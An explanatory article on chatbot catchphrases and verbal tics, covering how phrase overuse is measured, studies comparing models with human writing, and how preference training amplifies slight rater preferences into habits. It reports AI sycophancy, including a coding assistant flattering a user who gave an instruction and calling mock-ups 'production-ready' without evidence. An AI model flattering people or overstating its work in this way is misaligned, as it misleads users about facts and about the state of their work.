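# Chatbot catchphrases: how they spread, which ones people notice, and whether they reveal the user a model is tuned for

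## What is a chatbot catchphrase, and what is an assumed user?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use certain words and phrases far more often than people do. A few of these habits have become jokes, including "You're absolutely right!" In July 2025, Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, asked a user whether it should delete a piece of code. The user typed "Yes please," and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!" The bug report that made the phrase famous opens with this exchange. Jadhav (2026) points out in *Claudialect* that the reply could not have meant agreement. "Yes please" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and the fitting response was to delete the code.

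If nothing in the conversation called for the phrase, where did it come from, and does it reveal anything about the person it addresses? A chatbot that responds to an instruction with praise may have been built for people who like praise, but "user" can refer to several different people, and some phrases that look like habits are not habits.

### Verbal tics and catchphrases

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and public complaints about eight developers' models. It defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", meaning that the model repeats it largely regardless of whether the context calls for it. Repetition alone doesn't make a tic, since a technical explanation has to repeat its technical terms, and someone who has described a bad week may need reassurance.

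The review sorts tics into seven kinds. Five mainly concern wording, and the table gives a typical example of each, along with a case where the same words would be fine.

| Kind | Example | A warranted use |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | "delve", "intricate" | A plainer word would lose a distinction |
| Stock openings and closings | An offer of more help after a complete answer | The task has an obvious next step |
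| Sentence templates | "It's not just a tool, it's a partner" | The reader holds the view that the sentence denies |
| Praise | "Great question!" | The question is unusually good, and the answer shows why |
| Canned empathy | "That sounds really difficult" | The reply goes on to the particulars of the person's trouble |

The other two kinds are repetition within a single conversation and excess, such as headings and caveats in a reply that needed one line. The kinds overlap, since "You're absolutely right!" is both a stock opening and praise.

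Jadhav explains how a phrase can fail to fit the moment using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation: say as much as the other person needs and no more, say only what you have grounds for, be relevant, and be clear. "You're absolutely right!" is more than anyone needed. When Claude Code called mock-ups of a user interface "production-ready", it claimed a result without evidence. "Load-bearing" is a good metaphor for a part that holds up the rest, but it stops distinguishing such parts from others once a model applies it to functions and paragraphs alike.

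A catchphrase is a verbal tic that many people recognise and associate with chatbots, or with one chatbot in particular. A model can have a tic for years without it becoming a catchphrase, because a tic depends only on how the model uses a phrase, while a catchphrase also requires readers to notice it.

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or reassurance that the facts do not warrant. Wu and colleagues distinguish it from verbal tics because each can occur without the other. An assistant can endorse a false belief once without using a stock phrase, or open every reply with the same compliment and still firmly correct the user's mistake. Tics can be found by counting phrases, but finding sycophancy requires checking whether the situation warranted what the model endorsed. The reply to "Yes please" is hard to place in either category because it was worded as agreement but there was no claim to agree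 with.

### How a chatbot is made

A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, which companies set in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in a very large collection of text (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). After each wrong prediction, the training process adjusts the values slightly to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions.

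In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on chosen example answers, some written by people and some by other models. The model learns from these examples how to answer, and it picks up their style as well as their content.

Preference training comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Usually a second model learns to imitate the raters, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. That score is the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. When raters choose the answers, their tastes influence what the model learns. Jadhav cites 2023 research by Anthropic, which found that raters tended to prefer the answer that agreed with them.

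After training, the values stay fixed until the company trains the model again, but the text the model receives changes from one conversation to the next. That text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or from a business that builds on its model. Users can often add standing instructions of their own. So a phrase might come from the pretraining text, the examples, the raters' choices or an instruction, and a reader who sees only the reply can't tell which.

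Some of the words on the screen don't come from the model. While Claude Code works, ordinary software picks a verb such as "Flibbertigibbeting" at random from a list of about 185 and shows it in the terminal. Jadhav stresses that a person wrote that list and that a setting can replace it. Trained phrases have no such setting. Users write rules against them in an instruction file, but by Jadhav's account the model breaks those rules. The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" comes from both the software and the model. Claude Code's software adds it to the record of a code change, and several users have reported that when they switch this off, the model writes the line itself.

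The difference affects what we can infer about a phrase's audience. Somebody at Anthropic chose "Flibbertigibbeting" and presumably expected programmers to enjoy it, whereas "You're absolutely right!" may have become a catchphrase without anyone deliberately choosing it.

### Measuring overuse

Complaints show that people notice a phrase, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many conversations passed without it. Wu and colleagues propose two measures that start from a known set of responses by one model, in one language and on one kind of task. Let $N$ be the number of responses. For a phrase $p$, let $x_i$ be 1 if response $i$ contains the phrase and 0 if it does not. Let $A_i$ be 1 if human annotators judge at least one of its occurrences there unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. Then

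$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \qquad\qquad U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i A_i$$

$I_p$ is the share of responses that contain the phrase, and $U_p$ is the share that contain it without good reason. A computer can measure $I_p$ by searching for the phrase. Measuring $U_p$ takes judgement, so annotators need examples of both proper use and misuse, and a study should report how often they agreed with one another.

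Unlike those two measures, the rate ratio compares the model with people. It is how often a phrase occurs in model text divided by how often it occurs in comparable human text, usually counted per fixed number of words. The following example uses invented numbers for replies to programming questions, where the phrase occurs at most once per reply.

| Invented figures | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
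| Replies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average length | 300 words | 100 words |
| Replies containing "you're absolutely right" | 240 | 6 |
| Share containing it | 12% | 0.3% |
| Replies where it is unwarranted | 180 | 1 |
| Share where it is unwarranted | 9% | 0.05% |
| Occurrences per 10,000 words | 4 | 0.3 |

The phrase qualifies as a tic, and isn't merely common, because three quarters of the model's uses here (180 out of 240) are unwarranted. The model uses it 40 times as often as people do per reply, but the rate ratio per word is only about 13 (4 divided by 0.3), because the model's replies are three times as long and give any phrase more chances to appear. People used the phrase only six times. If they had used it three times, the rate ratio would have doubled with no change in the model.

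The choice of human text matters at least as much. Encyclopaedia articles almost never tell readers that they are right, so comparing a model with an encyclopaedia would produce an enormous ratio that meant very little. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for human text that matches the model's in register and purpose. They also want each study to state which variants of a phrase it counted, and to record the date and exact version of the model. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name.

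Anthropic has published a rate that takes judgement to measure, though for sycophancy rather than for a phrase. It used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier checked whether Claude held its position when challenged and whether its praise was in proportion to the merit of an idea. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall figure alone would have hidden these differences, which is a good reason to measure each kind of task separately.

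### Four meanings of "the user"

When people say that a model is tuned for a certain user, they may mean its actual users, whom a company could count and survey, or the audience its makers intend, which shows in plans, advertisements and instructions to raters. The assumed user is the kind of person a model's answers address by default, before the real user has given any cues. The inferred user is the picture of the user a model forms from cues in a particular conversation, such as spelling, technical vocabulary or a mention of homework.

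These can all differ from one another. Suppose a company builds an assistant for professional programmers, and many students start using it. The assistant might explain every step by default, as if to a beginner, but answer tersely when someone pastes in an expert's error report.

A much simpler chatbot shows the gap between assumed and real users. Dippold (2022), in *Making the case for audience design in conversational AI*, studied trial conversations with a program that books medical appointments over WhatsApp. A tester whom Dippold calls "Miriam" wrote as she might to a receptionist, asking if she could book a scan and offering any day next week except Wednesday. The program listed times without settling the day, then twice asked her to rephrase. Another tester, "John", typed "Schedule", "March 23" and "Morning", and soon had his appointment. The program fitted John's way of writing and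 not Miriam's, though perhaps nobody at the company set out to serve people who type like him.

Literary critics call a figure of this sort the "implied reader". Wayne Booth coined the term in 1961 for the author's image of the recipient, as far as the text itself establishes that image, according to *Implied Reader* (Schmid, 2013). In the 1970s, Wolfgang Iser developed the idea and treated the implied reader as a structure of the text, "in no way to be identified with any real reader". Schmid distinguishes the implied reader from the intended reader, who exists only in the author's imagination and whom scholars can reconstruct only from the author's statements or other evidence outside the text. Authors also misjudge their public, so an implied reader may not resemble any actual reader.

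Iser's version applies to chatbots better than Booth's, because a trained phrase has no single author with a reader in mind. Schmid also distinguishes a text's presumed addressee, who can follow it, from its ideal recipient, who takes up the attitude it invites. The presumed addressee of Tolstoy's late works needs little more than Russian and a knowledge of the social norms of the day, but their ideal recipient shares Tolstoy's rather unusual values. The presumed addressee of "You're absolutely right!" needs hardly anything beyond English. Its ideal recipient is someone who enjoys hearing it, but that is a guess about a person's feelings, and the phrase alone is weak evidence for it.

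Hongisto (2025), in *Implied Reader*, reports that some critics think the idea of an implied reader rests on speculation nobody can verify, and that scholars should study real readers instead. Hongisto also notes that researchers have extended the idea to an "implied user" of software, meaning the user its designer had in mind. The same criticism applies to the implied user, because describing the sort of person who would love a given catchphrase does not prove who was meant to read it.

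Sociolinguists, who study how language varies with society, have measured how speakers change their style for different audiences. In New Zealand in the 1970s, Allan Bell recorded four newsreaders who worked for two radio stations from the same studios. One station, YA, had a higher-status audience than the other, the local community station ZB. Bell counted how often each reader softened the "t" in words like "writer", so that it sounded like "rider". All four did it more on ZB. The readers, the studios and the kind of news were the same, and only the audiences differed. Drawing on this and many other studies, Bell argued in *Language style as audience design* (1984) that speakers shape their style mainly in response to the people they address.

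Bell's account of shops and offices comes closest to the chatbot case. In his account, staff in brief contacts use a style that suits the normal client, and they adapt to the actual person only if the conversation lasts. The sociolinguist William Labov asked staff at three New York department stores the same question. Their pronunciation of "r" followed the status of the store's usual customers, although Labov was the one asking each time. In longer conversations, a travel agent in Cardiff shifted her speech on average about 55% of the way towards that of her lower-class clients. The store staff's style corresponds to an assumed user, and the travel agent's adjustment to an inferred one.

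Even among people, though, style alone isn't enough to identify the audience. The newsreaders on YA were moving away from how their listeners spoke and towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of British broadcasting, because they were aiming at what the audience admired. *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, a later textbook by Bell, includes the objection that the radio study argued by elimination, crediting the audience with whatever the other factors had failed to explain. Bell accepts some of the criticisms listed there but doesn't say whether this is one of them. The radio study could at least compare two known audiences, whereas someone who infers an assumed user from a catchphrase typically has one style, no second audience, and a training process that could have produced the same words in several other ways.

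## Which phrases recur, and do different models share them?

The best current counts of chatbot phrases come from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Tells* (Druck, September 2026) compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days later, and Graphite's October update of *AI Tells* (2026) covers ten models and 9,974 matched topics.

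The human articles all predate ChatGPT. Graphite asked the models to summarise and rewrite them, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026). Franzen (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the prompt, which was the same for every model, neither asked for imitation of human authors nor warned against known habits, so the counts show how each model writes when nobody requests a style.

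### What Graphite found

Graphite calls a pattern a "tell" if it occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human-written ones, after adjusting for the amount of text. A tell can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a "frame" with a gap in it, such as "why _ matters". Rare patterns don't qualify. The table gives some of the rates for recent models, with the human rate set at 1.

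| Model | Pattern | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Em dash | 0.12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrective framing, such as "rather than" and "not just" | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Intensifiers, such as "absolutely" and "highly" | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | "Less X, more Y" comparisons | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | "dependable" | 23 |
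| Claude Opus 5.5 | "is more than a _ it" | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" | 116 |

The best-known signs of machine writing are no longer reliable. Claude Opus 5 used the em dash about as often as people did, at 2.92 per 1,000 words. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 per 1,000, so an em dash is now much more likely to appear in a person's article than in one by Opus 5.5. Druck told Franzen that developers have probably targeted the best-known signs, though this was a guess.

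New habits have mostly replaced the less famous old ones. Graphite found 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer than in Opus 5, but many are different. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is genuinely" only 1/26 as often. Astra has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models share only 45% of the tells found in either. In a February 2025 study, Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked for the next 500. ChatGPT used words like "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 150 times as often as people, according to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*.

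Graphite also compared how often each model uses every word, common or rare, with how often people use it. By that measure, Opus 5.5 is 19% closer to human writing than Opus 5 was, and Astra is 8% further from it than Sol. So removing the em dash doesn't guarantee that a model's vocabulary will be more human, and a model whose vocabulary becomes more human can still have thousands of tells.

"This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are three tells but arguably one habit, so 2,548 is not a count of separate habits. The largest ratios also tend to rest on very few human uses, so a handful more or fewer would change them sharply. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to find candidate phrases in one sample and measure them in another, which is sensible because the most extreme ratios out of thousands are usually partly due to luck.

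A ratio can also reflect the habits of the people whose writing is used for comparison. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which four chatbots wrote versions of the newspaper's articles from summaries. The Economist also checked the results against CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post to avoid mistaking its own quirks for the chatbots'.

A tell isn't necessarily a verbal tic, since nobody judged whether each use was warranted. Opus 5.5 uses "in practice" seven times as often as people do, but most of those uses may be fine. The bigger limitation for a study of catchphrases is that Graphite counted phrases in articles, which don't reply to anyone. They have little room for "Great question!" or "You're absolutely right!", so the counts don't measure how common those phrases are in conversation. Graphite is also a business that sells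 marketing services, but it has released its articles and counts for others to check.

### Statements that correct themselves

The corrective framing in Graphite's counts is a broad category. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studied a narrower habit, rejecting one description to replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the Greek name for going back to a statement to correct it. The correction about the course adds only grandeur, but Cicero used the device to add a fact when he told the Senate that the conspirator Catiline was alive and then, as if that were an understatement, that he even came into the Senate.

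Boggia asked three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) for short texts in eight genres, using prompts that never mentioned correction. Boggia compared these with human texts from sources such as Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Conan Doyle's fiction, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by Lincoln and other presidents. A program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" in both sets.

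| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

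The p column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the labels "human" and "Claude" were assigned at random. Claude used the figure more than humans did in speeches and less in informal answers, and no other gap was clearly larger than chance would produce. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models, which had rates of 37 and 46. Haiku's rate of 15 matched the human rate. Claude's promotional text had a rate of 26.4, but Boggia had no human promotional text to compare it with.

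Even the two notable results are tentative. Making seven comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, and a strict correction would require a p-value of about 0.007 or lower. Boggia acknowledges that neither result would meet that threshold. Another reason for caution is that the human speeches and essays are a century or more old.

The counting program may also overcount corrections, especially in human text. Boggia checked an Italian version against passages that two people had marked by hand. When the program flagged a correction, it was right 82% of the time in models' text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Nobody has checked the English version this way. If it were right equally often, only about 27 of the 33.5 corrections it counted in Claude's speeches would be real, and about 2.5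 of the 14.9 in people's. Claude would then use corrections 11 times as often as people, rather than 2.2 times. In informal answers, about 1.1 of Claude's 1.3 and 1.4 of people's 8.2 would be real, so most of the underuse would disappear. The Italian version also missed about half of the real corrections, so the true rates would be higher, but the ratios would stay the same if the program missed an equal share in both kinds of text. The Italian check was small, so these estimates aren't reliable, but they suggest that the overuse is more likely to be real than the underuse.

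The habit also appears in Italian. Claude's Italian argumentative essays contained 56.9 of these corrections per 10,000 words, against about 12 in the work of one human essayist, Cesare Beccaria. A one-line instruction to avoid the construction reduced Claude's rate to 17.2.

Boggia's explanation goes beyond this evidence. Boggia attributes the habit to promotional text on the web and, above all, to preference training, arguing that raters like confident phrasing. But Boggia measured only finished models from one developer, and acknowledges that testing the explanation would require comparing the same model before and after preference training. In a separate trial, Boggia fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on plain answers, and it almost stopped using the figure. This shows that example answers can remove the habit, but not which stage of training introduced it.

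Boggia found that Claude matches the human rate in journalism, while Graphite found that Astra uses corrective framing at 12 times the human rate. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies counted different constructions in different models, and only Graphite's count includes "rather than". Whether chatbots overuse "not X but Y" depends on the genre, the model and what the researcher counts as an instance.

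### Figures to leave out

Some figures from Wu and colleagues no longer stand. Earlier versions of their paper, first posted in April 2026, scored models on a tic index and reported a study of 120 people. The current version is a critical review of evidence up to 1 October 2026. In it, Wu and colleagues say they collected no new model responses and recruited no participants, and they now offer their measures as a plan for future studies. The old index scores and 120-person results should not be cited as findings, though copies may still be in circulation.

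The review is still useful for its definitions and its survey of other work. It also notes that few comparable measurements exist for the newest models, which is one reason to take Graphite's counts seriously despite their source.

### Evidence that models converge

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of convergence, one model repeating its own answers and different models giving the same answer. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

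Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some wording matched exactly across models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

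Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is a weak baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore used the original answers to measure pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest average between models is about what different ideas would produce.

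The effect shrinks under this test but doesn't disappear. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-model pairs in the original study, even though that study used a setting meant to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river.

Different models may converge on comparing time to a river because they lost variety in training or because they accurately reproduce a human cliché. People have made the comparison since Heraclitus, but neither team measured how often they make it today, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this by paying people online for answers, but gave up because they suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots.

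Similarity of meaning is also only indirect evidence about phrases. *Antislop* (2025), a project to find and remove repetitive patterns, provides more direct evidence. It lists the words and three-word sequences that each of 67 models most overuses compared with people, a human comparison that Jiang and colleagues lacked. The word "flickered" is among the top 120 words for 66 of the 67 models. The sequence "voice barely whisper", listed without its small words, is among the top 40 for 46 of them. This is the best evidence here that models share particular wording.

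The entries seem to come from fiction, however, and some look like artifacts of the test. "Containment" and "addendum" are in the top 120 for about three quarters of the models. They sound like words from a certain kind of science-fiction story, and perhaps the models wrote more of those stories than the human authors did.

### Evidence that each model has its own style

Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, easily found differences between ChatGPT's and Gemini's writing. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, she describes comparing hundreds of their short texts about diabetes using Delta, a method scholars use to work out who wrote a disputed text. Delta measures how far apart two sets of texts are in their use of common words, and a smaller distance makes a shared author more likely. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was at a distance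 of 0.92 from ChatGPT's texts as a whole and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's texts was at 0.84 from Gemini's as a whole and 1.45 from ChatGPT's.

Rudnicka then compared the most frequent three-word sequences. Gemini used "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT only 25 times. ChatGPT favoured "blood glucose levels", which Gemini used once. The counts cover one topic in one collection, which isn't enough to conclude that Gemini was addressing patients and ChatGPT clinicians. Differences in register have many possible causes besides audience.

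Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). On answers it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

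To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues damaged the texts in various ways and trained new classifiers on the results:

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| The answers translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Summaries of the answers by another model | 58.1% |

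Word choice alone is therefore nearly enough to tell the models apart. The most telling phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Few people would joke about phrases this dull. The classifier still did well after translation into Chinese, which removed every English phrase, so the models also differed in what they said and how they organised it.

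Graphite's newer data are consistent with this. In the September study, Druck found that 65% of the nearly 13,000 tells were unique to one family of models, meaning successive versions from one developer.

### How both can be true

*Antislop* compares models with people, while Sun and colleagues compare models with one another. Suppose that people use a phrase once in 100,000 words, one model uses it 20 times and another uses it 60 times. Both models share the habit of overusing the phrase, but each occurrence is still three times as likely to come from the second model as from the first.

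A single phrase is weak evidence of which model wrote a text, but several phrases together can be strong evidence. If ten independent phrases each favoured the same model by 2 to 1, the combined odds would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. Words in real text are not independent, so the true gain is smaller. Even so, a classifier given a few hundred words can identify the model almost every time, using differences that no reader would notice.

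*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) compares the three words with which each model most often opens a poem. The models draw on much the same openings, but each has its own favourites. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS began 7.9% of its poems with "in the hush". Six of the common openings start with "beneath the". Nearly all the favourite openings also appeared in at least one other model family. The exception was the dust motes that open poems by Google's Gemma 3.

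Sun and colleagues got a similar result with their classifier. When they trained it without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8% to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the models it had been trained on, so this shows only that ChatGPT was the nearest match. But if every style were equally distinct, Grok's answers might have been spread evenly among the other models. They also found that training two models on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them much harder to tell apart, so shared training data is one way for styles to converge.

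How much models appear to share also depends on how narrowly a phrase is defined. Astra overuses "not simply", Opus 5 overuses "less like a _ and more like", and Opus 5.5 overuses "rather than simply". The wording differs, but all three phrases describe a thing by contrast with something else. Graphite's cut-off also exaggerates the differences between models, because a phrase used at 2.1 times the human rate in Claude and 1.9 times in GPT would count as unique to Claude.

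So the models share kinds of phrase more than exact wording. Contrast of this sort appears in models from competing companies, so it is poor evidence of which users any one company had in mind. Wording peculiar to one family could be better evidence, but it can change abruptly. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its successor, and it's hard to believe that Anthropic's intended audience changed nearly as much.

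## Why does training turn a few phrases into habits?

In preference training, a small change in the reward can produce a large change in how often a model uses a phrase. This may be why "is genuinely" became so much rarer from one version of Claude to the next.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Besides making high-scoring answers more likely, preference training penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, because a model that chases the score alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to a certain message, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

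$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures the drift, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus β times the drift of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Drift is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so nothing does better than $\pi^*$. This is a standard result, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat $\pi^*$ as the target that training moves towards.

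Now suppose that every answer containing a certain phrase earns an extra reward of δ, and that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. The bonus multiplies the weight of each answer containing the phrase by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. The odds of the phrase (the probability that an answer contains it, divided by the probability that it doesn't) therefore grow by the same factor:

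$$\text{odds after}=e^{\delta/\beta}\times\text{odds before}$$

If δ/β is 2, the factor is about 7.4. The table shows what happens to a phrase that starts in 1% of answers if each trained model becomes the starting point for another round with the same bonus.

| | Odds of the phrase | Share of answers containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 1% |
| After round 1 | 0.075 | 7% |
| After round 2 | 0.55 | 36% |
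| After round 3 | 4.1 | 80% |

The first round would be easy to miss. By the third, most answers contain the phrase, although the raters' taste hasn't changed at all.

That taste can be very slight. In the usual mathematical model of raters, an answer that scores δ higher than its rival wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$. With a bonus of 0.1, raters pick the answer with the phrase 52.5% of the time. If β is 0.05, even this small bonus makes δ/β equal 2.

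Juzek and Ward (2025) found a preference of about this size in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They used Meta's Llama to write many versions of the same scientific abstracts, then paired versions rich in words Llama had picked up after pretraining with versions that had few of them. People recruited to stand in for raters chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgements. Each pair differed by several words, so the preference for any single word was probably weaker, and the β of 0.05 is only an illustration. But the calculation shows that a preference too small for raters to notice could produce a conspicuous habit.

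So a catchphrase's frequency is also a poor guide to how much anyone liked it. In the example, a phrase ends up in 80% of answers because raters favoured it 52.5% of the time.

The example assumes that training reaches its optimum exactly, that the bonus is the same in every context, and that nothing else in training works against the phrase. Its most important assumption is that each round penalises drift only from the previous round's model. If every round penalised drift from the original model instead, repeating the training with the same bonus would leave the phrase at 7%.

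Preferences compound in a similar way, without any explicit reward, if a model retrains on outputs that people have picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that $t$ rounds of this are equivalent to preference training with β equal to $1/t$, provided people choose from a very large number of candidates each time. With fewer candidates, the change is slower. When people pick one picture out of four, for example, a round can at most quadruple the probability of any given picture. Variety disappears in the long run if the model trains only on its own selected outputs, but adding real data in every round limits how far it drifts. The paper's experiments used simple artificial data and small images, so they support the arithmetic but aren't direct evidence about phrases.

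Raters' taste may also change. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, the word-heavy version won 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced" and only 46.6% when it did. They noticed this only after collecting the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. If so, raters can turn against a phrase they used to favour once they recognise it, and later training could make the phrase less common.

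### Why raters don't penalise repetition

A rater who compares two answers to one message can object to a phrase that is out of place there, but can't see that the model has used the same phrase in thousands of other conversations. The scoring model that learns from raters also scores each answer separately. If a chatbot begins a thousand replies with "Great question!", each score includes the small bonus for that phrase and none accounts for the repetition. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this problem with a creature metaphor in its own models, which was harmless in a single answer but hard to miss once it had become a habit.

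The drift penalty measures change from the starting model, so it penalizes a change in how often the model uses a phrase rather than repetition itself. If the starting model already uses a phrase in 80% of its answers, the penalty discourages moving away from that rate.

Comparisons also become less informative as a habit grows. If 80% of answers contain the phrase, two independently written answers both contain it 64% of the time and both lack it 4% of the time. Raters can choose between an answer with the phrase and one without it in only the remaining 32% of pairs, and there they still favour the phrase slightly.

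As a remedy, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes end up in proportion to their rewards. An answer with a reward of 1.1 would then appear only 1.1 times as often as one with a reward of 1. To use this against a catchphrase, a developer would have to decide which answers count as the same outcome. Two replies about different subjects that both open with "Great question!" would count as different outcomes unless the developer grouped replies by their openings.

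### Mode collapse and typicality bias

Mode collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when training concentrates a model on a few high-scoring ways of answering. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it results from the training objective itself, rather than a fault in how training pursues that objective. Small differences in reward lead to probabilities that differ by a large factor. With a reward gap of 0.1, the factor is 7.4 if β is 0.05, and $e^{100}$ if β is 0.001, which leaves effectively one answer. When two answers earn equal rewards, training preserves the ratio between their probabilities, so an answer that started nine times as likely as the other stays nine times as likely.

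The raters' own habits may narrow the range further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar wording even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues express the idea by adding a term to the reward:

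$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, for which the starting model's own probability serves as a measure. (They also include a term for random noise.) Substituting this into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

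If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so training exaggerates existing differences in probability. Suppose three equally good openings start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same message with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when one base model measured predictability and 0.65 when another did, each with a margin of 0.07 either way.

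The result is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they do so out of bias. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the estimate is based on average predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

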